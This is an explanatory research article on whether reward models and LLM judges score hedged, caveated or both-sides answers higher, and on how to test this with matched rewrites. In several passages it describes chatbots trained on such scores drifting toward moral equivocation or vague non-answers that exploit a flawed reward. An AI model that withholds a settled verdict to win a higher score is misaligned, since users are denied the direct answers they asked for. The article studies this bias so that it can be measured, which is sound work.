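# Do reward models and LLM judges prefer hedged, caveated and both-sides answers?

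## Reward models, LLM judges and hedged answers

Reward models and LLM judges automatically score chatbot answers. A reward model gives each answer a number, and developers train it to predict which of two answers a human rater would choose. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score one answer or pick the better of two. Developers rely on both because human ratings are slow and expensive, and a chatbot in training writes far more answers than people could read. The chatbot tends to produce more of whatever the scorers systematically rate higher. One suspected bias is toward answers that hedge, pile on qualifications, or set out two sides and choose neither.

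Some moral questions have a clear answer, such as whether a factory foreman was wrong to lock the fire exits during shifts to stop workers from taking breaks. A direct answer would be: "Yes. Locking the exits put everyone on the floor at risk of burning to death, and a few lost minutes of work cannot justify that." A both-sides answer would be: "There are two sides to this. A foreman answers for output, and unscheduled breaks slow the line. Workers need a way out in an emergency. Which matters more depends on your priorities."

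Most people would want the direct verdict. It isn't obvious without testing which reply a given scorer will rank higher, because the both-sides answer is polite, mentions more considerations and contains little that a grader could mark as false. If the both-sides answer scores higher and developers train the chatbot (the "policy") on that score, the chatbot learns moral equivocation, which means withholding or blurring a verdict on a moral question that the intended raters regard as settled.

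### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the data were quite noisy. Other projects ask raters how much better one answer is, but they usually discard that information before training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). The training data then don't distinguish a rater who found the both-sides answer slightly more tactful from one who found it far better.

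"Chosen" also means only "better than the alternative shown". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a real pair as its running example. The user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, then warned that political positions can change and advised checking recent sources. The rater reasonably chose the longer reply, but the pair doesn't record whether the name, the caveat or the extra length led to that choice. A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs could learn to treat the caveat itself as a sign of quality. The two fire-exit replies have the same problem, so a fair test needs versions matched in content.

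To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model, remove its output layer and attach a small one that produces a single number. They then fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If the two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a rater chooses answer 1 is

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

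where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it reduces the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is 0.69 when the two scores are level and falls to 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1.

Only the gap counts. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. And the formula runs backwards: if raters choose answer 1 with probability $p$, the gap that fits their behavior is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Suppose raters see many pairs that are alike except that one answer hedges, and they choose the hedged one 55% of the time. The gap is then

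$$\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$$

A 55 to 45 lean toward the hedged answer is small enough that someone reading the pairs would probably miss it, but a reward model that fits the data well will still add about 0.20 to the hedged answer's score, on average, for the hedge alone. For comparison, a choice rate of 73% corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.0, and 90% to about 2.2.

A developer can use an LLM judge without any such fitting, by giving it instructions, the question and the answers. The standard reference, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), distinguishes pairwise comparison (A, B or a tie), scoring a single answer, and grading against a reference solution. In that paper, GPT-4 as judge matched human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other.

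Even a judge with high average agreement can have consistent biases. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in other words, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version better in 91.3% of cases, against 8.7% for GPT-4. Those models are long obsolete, but a judge's biases still come from its training and the wording of the prompt, and nobody has fitted either to the raters whose opinion is supposed to count. The pairwise prompt from that work lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as things to consider. It doesn't list willingness to commit to an answer, and a judge may well rate a reply that presents two positions as deeper.

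The points a judge gives on a grading scale aren't Bradley-Terry scores either, so the conversion from 55% to 0.20 doesn't apply to them. But a judge that picks the better of two answers can label preference pairs in place of human raters, and its leanings then enter training the same way theirs do.

### How training uses the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Without a brake, this pushes the policy toward anything the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In its basic form, training then maximizes the average of

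$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the probability that the policy gives to that answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become much more common than it was at the start needs a higher score to offset the penalty. The penalty limits the spread of hedging but does not remove the preference for hedging from the score. It is also less common than it was. Lambert notes that many developers who adapted these methods to reasoning models, where a program can check the answer, have switched the penalty off.

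Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same penalized objective and solved it for the reward. Any policy, they showed, is the best possible policy for some reward, namely $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is the reward model's loss with the policy's own probabilities inside it:

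$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Each training step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so, and the steps are largest for pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. If the chosen answers in a dataset hedge more than the rejected ones, the policy picks that up straight from the pairs, and developers have no standalone reward model in which to look for the fault.

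Best-of-n selection does not change the policy. The chatbot writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. (In rejection sampling, a close relative, developers then train the policy on the top answers; Lambert reports 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt in successful versions.) The highest-scoring answer is chosen however small its lead. Between two otherwise level answers, an edge of 0.20 decides the choice every time, even though the raters behind it split 55 to 45. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) covers both best-of-n and reinforcement learning and warns that either can lead to over-optimization, where the score keeps rising but the quality it was meant to measure falls.

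A reward can produce vague answers without favoring vagueness. *Better Call Reward* (2026) analyzes a model trained on yes-or-no legal questions with a flawed reward, which rose with surface features such as length, citations and jargon and did not penalize leaving out the answer. The paper proves that, under this reward, a policy that never commits to an answer scores at least as well as one that does, provided their surface features match. It scores strictly better if committed answers tend to be shorter. The model was also limited to 256 tokens (word fragments), and the reward for length kept rising past that limit, so a closing "yes" or "no" took up space that more legal prose could have filled. The paper's remedy is to make the reward depend on whether the model commits to an answer.

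### Hedges, caveats and other ways of not committing

People use "hedging" for several different things, and a scorer could treat each of them differently. Applied to the foreman:

| Kind of answer | What the wording does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | States a judgment plainly | "The foreman was wrong." |
| Hedge | Lowers the speaker's commitment to the claim | "I think the foreman was probably wrong." |
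| Caveat | Adds a qualification, exception or warning and leaves the claim standing | "The foreman was wrong, though the owner may share the blame." |
| Both-sides answer | Sets out opposing views and endorses none | "Some would put safety first, others the foreman's duty to the firm." |
| Refusal | Declines to answer | "I can't give an opinion on that." |

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the linguistic idea of a hedge to George Lakoff, who in 1973 challenged the view that every sentence is simply true or false, and to Bruce Fraser, who described hedges as a way to signal how committed a speaker is to a statement. On Fraser's account, the hedged reply about the foreman still contains a verdict, while the both-sides answer contains none, even if its tone is confident.

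Researchers' measurements often combine these kinds of hedging, or detect one and miss another. The grading instructions in *Jagged Judges* (2026) count opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats all as hedging, on a single scale from 1 to 5 whose top end describes a response that has become "non-committal or overly balanced". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) instead counts words, treating "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear" as hedges and "clearly" and "definitely" as boosters, and skips a marker if a word like "not" comes just before it. The both-sides reply quoted at the start, about output and priorities, contains no hedges by that word list, but would presumably score at or near the top of the 1-to-5 scale. Two studies that measure hedging in these different ways could therefore report opposite results and both be right.

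A hedged answer is sometimes the right one. A radiologist with a blurry image ought to write "possible fracture". Thoughtful people who have heard all the arguments still disagree about whether a doctor may help a terminally ill patient to die, and a both-sides answer reports that disagreement accurately. Refusing to answer is sometimes right too, and scorers can undervalue it. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found that models acting as scorers frequently favored an attempted answer over an abstention when the supplied documents were not enough to answer from.

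The foreman's case doesn't justify a hedged verdict, because the question supplies the facts and the motive, and no serious school of thought takes the other side. A caveat about the owner's share of the blame is fine, since it doesn't change the verdict. The InstructGPT paper has a similar example about a factual question. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result and listed the factors involved before it described the pumpkin's destruction. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their instructions, which told contractors to reward epistemic humility.

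### Two claims that seem to conflict

One line of research concludes that scorers punish uncertainty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) hold that a competent reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of answers to knowledge and reasoning questions, and scored them with five reward models. In all five, the preface tended to lower the scores of wrong answers, when by this ranking it should have raised them. The models' accuracy at identifying the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer had the preface.

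Other research concludes that scorers reward caution. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) softened 96 answers to questions about images, changing "there is" to "there appears to be", while keeping the underlying claims. Three LLM judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, scored the softened answers 0.17 to 0.20 points higher on average on the grading scale. The edit also added stock opening phrases such as "Based on the visual information in the image", so the increase can't be attributed to the hedges alone.

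The two results appear compatible. Fein and colleagues tested reward models, while Liang and colleagues tested LLM judges. The phrases also differ. A speaker who says "I'm not entirely sure" is admitting doubt, whereas "there appears to be" is closer to ordinary careful description, so a scorer might penalize one and reward the other. Both experiments used questions with a checkable answer, mostly about facts, reasoning or the contents of a picture. Neither was designed to study moral questions, and neither tested a both-sides answer, so the results don't predict how a scorer would treat the foreman's case.

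## How to test a preference for hedging with the content held fixed

If we sort a sample of answers into hedged and direct, a gap between their average scores may not reflect a preference for hedging, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Chatbots probably hedge more on hard questions, where they also make more mistakes. Hedged answers tend to be longer and more polite, and some contain very little information. Any of these differences could produce the gap.

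*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a set of preference pairs in which the chosen answer is the more polite one. The chosen answer is also 29% longer and has 37% more hedges. It contains an exclamation mark in 41% of pairs, while the rejected answer never contains one. Sorting these answers by hedging would therefore also sort them by politeness and length.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that a difference between average scores measures a correlation even with unlimited data, so an attribute that a reward model ignores can appear to have a large effect. If the negative film reviews in a sample also have more typos, a test of whether the model gives higher scores to positive reviews is partly a test of whether it penalizes typos.

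### Rewriting an answer and scoring it twice

The alternative is to edit the hedging and leave everything else alone. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, do this for any attribute that one can describe in a sentence:

1. Choose a kind of prompt and sample answers from several chatbots.
2. Have another language model rewrite each answer to add or remove the attribute, changing as little as possible.
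3. Score both versions with the same reward model, as answers to the same prompt.
4. Subtract one score from the other, and average over all the pairs.

Applied to hedging, the result is the hedging effect:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\, r(x, y_i^{\text{hedged}}) - r(x, y_i^{\text{direct}}) \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $i$ numbers the pairs of answers to that prompt, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. If $H$ is positive, the hedged wording scores higher. For an LLM judge that only picks a winner, each pair counts as 1 if the judge picks the hedged version, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. An average of 0.5 means no preference.

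Some related measures omit the direction of the change. *DynaCF* (2026) also rewrites answers without changing their meaning, but it records the absolute change in the reward model's margin, which shows how easily wording sways the model but not whether the model favors hedging.

Whether a test adds "possibly" to a confident answer or deletes it from a cautious one can also matter, because the two edits start from different answers. Reber and colleagues found that the two directions can give substantially different effects. That seems quite likely for hedging, since there may be a reason a chatbot hedged an answer unprompted. *RewardExplainer* (2026) therefore makes two complementary rewrites and treats the evidence as stronger when both move the score as expected.

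Templates can add hedges without a model rewriting the answer. Fein and colleagues added one fixed preface to every answer, which made each answer longer but left the rest of its text unchanged. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) similarly tested LLM judges with markers of confidence or doubt that don't change whether an answer is correct. Templates are less realistic, however, because they test a stock phrase in a stock sentence, and a reward model might react differently to a hedge in the middle of a paragraph.

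### Rewriting models make other changes too

Reber and colleagues built a test where they knew the right answer. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review shouldn't affect a reward model's score, so the true effect should be close to zero. But when GPT-4o rewrote the reviews to change the first letter, it also corrected the typos without being asked. One misspelled review scored −7.6 and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, so starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score by 2 points.

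The remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o rewrote the second version to start with a vowel again, and the result again scored −5.6. The two rewrites score the same because both have had their typos fixed. To test for hedging, one would compare the hedged rewrite with a direct version made from it, and leave out the original answer's score.

Simple averages also gave much larger effects than double rewriting did for length, complexity and helpfulness on real reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias toward long answers may be largely an artifact of simple averaging. None of this work examined hedging.

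The proof that double rewriting works needs two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score independently of the attribute. Hedging could easily violate the first. A model told to remove hedges might also add "clearly" or "without question", while a model told to add hedges wouldn't. The pair would then compare hedging with emphasis, and a second rewrite wouldn't cancel the error. Changing several things at once is also a problem, as when Liang and colleagues added hedges and stock opening phrases together.

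Wang and colleagues relied on other precautions. They told the rewriting model to keep the length, style and tone roughly the same and to leave existing mistakes alone. For tests of formatting, they also told it to preserve the factual content, which a test of hedging would need too. They used three rewriting models from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast), reasoning that a quirk of one model's style was unlikely to appear in all three.

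They then used GPT-5 mini to check the pairs. For 16 of the 17 attributes in the final test, it found the target attribute in more than 90% of the rewritten answers. The figure for the other attribute was 77%. It also graded each pair from 1 to 10 for unintended changes, where 10 meant that the versions differed only in the target attribute and 4 or 5 meant several avoidable edits. The great majority of pairs got a 9 or 10. A language model that saw only the pairs could usually guess which attribute had changed.

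These checks are useful but imperfect. GPT-5 mini graded its own rewrites along with the others'. To save money, Wang and colleagues used the original answer as the version without the attribute, which is the single-rewrite comparison that failed in the typo test. The instruction to leave mistakes alone should reduce that problem, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee the attribute is completely separated from other changes.

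The last precaution is to correct for the number of tests, because anyone who tests enough attributes will find some that seem to matter by luck. Wang and colleagues multiplied each p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the attribute had no effect) by the number of attributes tested. They also required the effect to hold for at least two of the three rewriting models, which they checked by doubling the second-smallest of the three p-values. If the three are 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.4, doubling the middle one gives 0.0004, and multiplying by 17 attributes gives 0.0068. This passes their threshold of 0.01 even though the rewrites from one model showed no significant effect. A study of hedging alone would need a similar correction if it tried six phrases on five reward models, since that makes 30 tests.

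Their method is poorly suited to detecting a preference for hedging in particular, because it counts an attribute as a bias only if the reward model prefers answers with it and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers answers without it. If both prefer both-sides answers, the search discards that attribute. None of the final 17 candidates came from moral dilemmas, one of the 20 topics they searched, but that is weak evidence that the reward model doesn't prefer hedging there.

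### Four versions of the fire-exit answer

Suppose a reward model scores four answers to the question of whether the foreman was wrong to lock the exits. The scores are invented.

| Version | Answer | Change in the claims | Invented score | Difference from plain verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | "The foreman was wrong. Locking the exits put everyone on the floor at risk of burning to death." | | 2.0 | |
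| With "I think" | "I think the foreman was wrong. Locking the exits put everyone on the floor at risk of burning to death." | None | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| With a caveat | "The foreman was wrong, though the owner may share the blame. Locking the exits put everyone on the floor at risk of burning to death." | Adds a claim about the owner | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| Both sides | "Some would call the foreman wrong, since locking the exits put everyone on the floor at risk of burning to death. Others would say a foreman has to keep the line running." | Removes the verdict, adds an opposing view | 2.4 | +0.4 |

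Only the "I think" version makes the same claims as the plain verdict, so only that comparison tests hedging with the content held fixed. In that comparison, the hedge lowers the score. Researchers who labeled the last three answers "hedged" and averaged them would get +0.17 and conclude that the reward model prefers hedging.

The caveat's +0.3 is hard to interpret because the reward model might give higher scores to qualifications, to longer answers, or to the point about the owner, which raters may have liked. A fairer comparison would add a clause of the same length to the plain verdict without qualifying it, such as "and the owner should have stopped it".

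The both-sides answer omits the verdict that the foreman was wrong. If it scores higher, the reward model prefers an answer with different content, which isn't evidence of a bias toward hedged wording. The comparison is still useful because moral equivocation consists of exactly this change in content. But the both-sides answer also adds the opposing view, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that addition from the effect of dropping the verdict. Scoring the both-sides answer with and without "The foreman was wrong" at the end could separate them.

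Testing a preference about content also requires a human standard, because the scores don't show which content should win. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers twice using Reber and colleagues' method for each of five attributes, including vagueness. They showed people 100 of the resulting pairs per attribute and collected three judgments per pair. They then measured how often a scorer preferred the altered answer and how often its choice differed from the human majority's. Both measures are needed because a scorer and a group of raters could each choose the vague answer half the time and still disagree about every pair.

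Their vagueness test also changes the content. In their example, the specific answer links exercise to less visceral fat, lower inflammation and a lower risk of diabetes. In the vague one, exercise "helps with weight" and "supports health". Because the vague answer leaves out those facts, a preference for it wouldn't show that a scorer favors phrases like "I think" or "perhaps".

### Comparing moral with factual questions

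A hedging effect on moral questions doesn't show that there is anything special about moral questions, since the same reward model might treat hedges the same way everywhere. One has to measure the effect on both kinds of question and subtract:

$$D = H_{\text{moral}} - H_{\text{factual}}$$

A positive $D$ doesn't by itself mean that hedging raises the score. Suppose that adding "I think" changes the average score by −0.5 on factual questions and by −0.2 on moral ones (both numbers are invented). Then $D$ is +0.3. The reward model penalizes hedging less on moral questions than on factual ones, but training would still push the policy toward direct answers on both.

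Comparing the raw scores of moral and factual answers would not be useful, because only score gaps between answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Calculating the gap within each prompt and then subtracting one gap from the other also works for other comparisons, such as between answers that favor opposite political sides.

Wang and colleagues found that a leading reward model strongly preferred lists in answers to how-to questions but had no such preference across a broad mixture of prompts. Pooling moral and factual questions could similarly hide an effect of hedging.

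Fein and colleagues' experiment has the right structure because it varies the answer's correctness and wording independently. A moral version could do the same with the kind of question and the wording, and ideally correctness too, because "I think the foreman was right" ought to score better than "The foreman was right".

The factual and moral questions must also have equally clear answers. If the factual questions are about capital cities and the moral ones about assisted dying, $D$ will mostly reflect how much people disagree. The fire-exit case should be compared with a factual question that is just as settled. Even then, the same hedge may mean something different in each. "I think Paris is the capital of France" sounds like doubt, but "I think the foreman was wrong" may just be how people state a moral opinion, and a reward model could score it more favorably for that reason. Testing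 several phrases would help, including some that can only express doubt.

Estimating the difference between the two effects also takes more data than estimating either one. If each effect has a margin of error of 0.15, their difference has a margin of about 0.21, and reducing that to 0.15 takes twice as many pairs of each kind. Hedging can easily have a significant effect on factual questions and no significant effect on moral ones even when the two effects are almost the same size, so reporting those two results is no substitute for estimating the difference.

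### How steadily LLM judges rate hedging

Researchers also use LLM judges to check that a rewrite added a hedge or to count how many answers hedge. *Jagged Judges* is the most detailed test of how consistently they do this. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and 14 judging tasks, two of which concern hedging. For those two, the judges rated 100 answers to political prompts such as "Would you support the position that...", once as hedged or not hedged and once on the 1-to-5 scale. Because the political questions are contested, the results don't bear directly on settled moral ones.

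Each judge first gave a verdict under no pressure. The researchers then repeated the prompt ten times, added random characters that the judge was told to ignore, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. In separate conversations they challenged the verdict for up to ten turns. The table gives the average share of hedging verdicts that changed.

| What the researchers did | Hedged or not | 1-to-5 scale |
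|---|---|---|
| Repeated the same prompt | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Added random characters | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Swapped the order of arguments | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Asked "Are you sure?" | 11.9% | 12.9% |
| Gave a counterargument | 30.1% | 11.3% |
| Cited a supposed expert | 39.1% | 16.1% |
| Invented three reviewers who disagreed | 54.0% | 31.6% |
| Had another model argue adaptively | 64.0% | 71.9% |

Without pressure, the hedging verdicts barely change, and they are steadier than those on most of the other tasks. For instance, when the judges had to tell AI writing from human writing, about 7% of yes-or-no verdicts changed on simple repetition. A judge that checks rewrites never gets pushback, so the top three rows are the relevant ones for these tests. But those rows don't show small changes, because a change on the 1-to-5 scale generally counts only if it is at least two points. A judge could shift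 a fifth of its ratings by one point, moving the average by 0.2, and still appear perfectly stable.

When the judges were challenged, 87.5% of the changes to their yes-or-no verdicts were to "hedged", but only 27.8% of the changes to their 1-to-5 ratings were toward more hedging. *Jagged Judges* suggests that this is because a rating can move down the scale gradually, while a yes-or-no verdict can only flip. The starting verdicts may also matter, since most of the challenges argued for the opposite of the judge's first verdict.

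Judges also varied widely around these averages. Across all six kinds of pressure, GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its yes-or-no hedging verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 12.5%. On the 1-to-5 scale, Sonnet kept 61.5%, and GPT-5 was the least steady judge at 23.8%. The hedging tasks have no agreed correct answers, so nobody can tell whether the changes were improvements. On the five datasets that do have correct answers, most changes were for the worse. The study has no human comparison group, and it used deliberately difficult cases, which probably made verdicts change more often under the milder kinds of pressure.

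A judge can give the same scores every time and still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the source of the hedging task, compared graders with one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall scores for how often six chatbots acknowledged opposing views correlated at 0.89 with Claude Opus 4.1's and 0.76 with GPT-5's, the lowest correlations of the three qualities measured. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a disagreement over even-handedness that is closer to the foreman's case. GPT-5, unlike Claude, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them merely acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people differ.

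How well a judge agrees with people depends on which people rated the text. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the gap. Anyone claiming that a judge recognizes hedging "as humans do" should therefore specify who the human raters were.

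Counting words gives the same result every time, but it can mislabel answers. The word list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* includes "may" but not "I think". Of the four fire-exit answers, the list would flag only the one with the caveat, because it says the owner "may" share the blame, and would miss the one true hedge. Someone still has to read a sample of the pairs, as Reber and colleagues did to judge the quality of their rewrites.

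## Experiments on factual questions, where uncertainty lowers the score

The most tightly controlled experiments on hedging mostly use questions with a known answer, such as trivia, school mathematics and exam questions. In nearly all of them, words of doubt lower the score for both right and wrong answers. None reports a separate result for moral questions.

### Openings that stop before the answer

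*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies to questions like "What is the capital of Palau?" Each reply was only an opening, such as "I think it's", without the answer. Across 183 pairs of questions and openings, the average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of uncertainty.

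The gap between plain and uncertain openings is 5.9 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also showed openings of all three kinds to 25 people and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain openings 86% of the time, on certain ones 89% and on uncertain ones about 10%. They treated "It's" and "I'm certain it's" almost alike, but the reward model scored them 3.2 points apart, so its scores don't depend only on how confident an opening sounds. The model seems to give lower scores to any opening that comments on the speaker's confidence, and the lowest to those that express doubt.

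This is weak evidence about real answers, which don't end at "maybe it's". The reward model was also small and is now old. When Fein and colleagues tested it on school mathematics, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for the source of the penalty in four datasets used to train this reward model. Uncertain wording appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Wording that expressed certainty was also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The researchers concluded that human annotators are biased against uncertainty.

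If the data has as many chosen texts as rejected ones, about 47% of the texts with uncertain wording were chosen, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(4.47/5.02) \approx -0.12$. The reward model's gap was about fifty times as large, too large for the raters' preference alone to explain. Perhaps the model scored "I'm not sure, maybe it's", with nothing after it, as a failure to answer.

The counts also don't control for correctness. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. At those rates, if raters ignored hedges and always picked the right answer over a wrong one, hedges would be more than twice as common in rejected answers as in chosen ones. In the data that Zhou and colleagues counted, they were only 1.12 times as common, so a preference for accuracy alone could explain the whole difference.

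Reward models might learn a penalty from such data even if no rater disliked hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, against 40.2% of unhedged ones. A reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones will score them more accurately, on average, if it marks hedged answers down. But that shortcut fails when two answers make the same claim and only one hedges.

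Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty before training on human preferences, and the reverse afterward. This is consistent with the policy learning the reward model's penalty on uncertainty, although other parts of the training could also have contributed.

### Confidence scores attached to good and bad answers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took preference pairs of complete answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models that covers chat, reasoning and safety. They added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of each answer. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. A prompt explained the scale.

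Leng and colleagues then compared each answer with itself, once with a high confidence score and once with a low one. Reward models preferred the high score on chosen answers, which is reasonable because those answers are better, but they also preferred it on rejected answers. When the chosen answer had the low score and the rejected answer had the high one, the reward models picked the rejected answer much more often than they did without confidence scores. The same happened with a policy trained by DPO, whose own probabilities can serve as a reward.

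Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One was to train the reward model further on four versions of each pair, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_c, h) - r(y_c, l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(y_r, l) - r(y_r, h)\big)$$

where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers, and $h$ and $l$ are high and low confidence. The first term raises the score of a chosen answer that states high confidence. The second raises the score of a rejected answer that states low confidence. This needs no new human labels, because the existing choices already show which answer should sound sure.

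The other correction leaves the reward model alone. The training program removes the confidence number, scores the bare answer, and adjusts the result:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the score of the bare answer, $\bar{r}$ a running average of recent scores, and $s$ the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1 point above the average and states 90% confidence, it gains 0.8. An answer 1 point below the average loses 0.8 if it states 90% confidence and gains 0.8 if it states 10%.

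Both corrections reduced the trained chatbots' calibration error, which is the average gap between their stated confidence and how often they are right. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, a Llama 3 model trained with the ordinary reward had a calibration error of 22.2 percentage points. The error was 12.1 points with the retrained reward model and 4.6 points with the adjusted score. Accuracy was about 77% in all three cases, and scores on a test of general conversation hardly changed.

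The corrections helped much less on mathematics problems that the chatbot had to answer without showing its work. It got only 10 to 12% of these right, and its calibration error stayed above 80 points with either correction.

Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models favor particular numbers. For each of five reward models, they measured the correlation between which label the model preferred on the right answer and whether it had ranked that answer first. The correlations ranged from about zero to 0.35, so even the best model had only a modest tendency to prefer confidence when it had ranked the right answer first.

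Numerical confidence labels are easy to control, but people usually hedge with words like "probably" in the middle of a sentence. A reward model may handle the two differently.

### LLM judges marking answers of equal correctness

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested judges with a benchmark called EMBER, which has two parts. The first contains 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to factual questions, and that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added to each answer one of the 20 most common phrases of certainty or one of the 20 most common phrases of doubt in Zhou and colleagues' counts, and people checked the edits. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the chatbot's answer, and judged whether the chatbot's answer was correct.

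With the reference answer supplied, a judge doesn't need tone as a clue. Even so, most judges accepted fewer answers that expressed doubt. These are the results for GPT-4's answers, as the percentage that each judge marked correct:

| Judge | Right answer, plain | Right answer, hedged | Wrong answer, plain | Wrong answer, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
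| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |

Unlike the other judges, GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged. The paper reports that larger judges were generally steadier, but GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, rejected many correct answers when they expressed doubt. The drop was smaller on the Bing chatbot's answers, from 88.9% to 82.3%.

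Some of the rejections are defensible. One edited answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names a television character, which a strict judge could treat as declining to answer. By Zhou and colleagues' counts, that phrase makes up about a tenth of the uses of the 20 most common expressions of doubt, so the drop in the table probably includes a penalty for near-refusal as well as one for hedging.

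The wording didn't affect people who did the same task. Nine annotators, three for each version, marked 100 answers, and they agreed with the benchmark's labels 87.3% of the time for plain answers, 87.3% for confident ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. However, they were checking answers against a reference, not choosing which of two answers they would rather receive.

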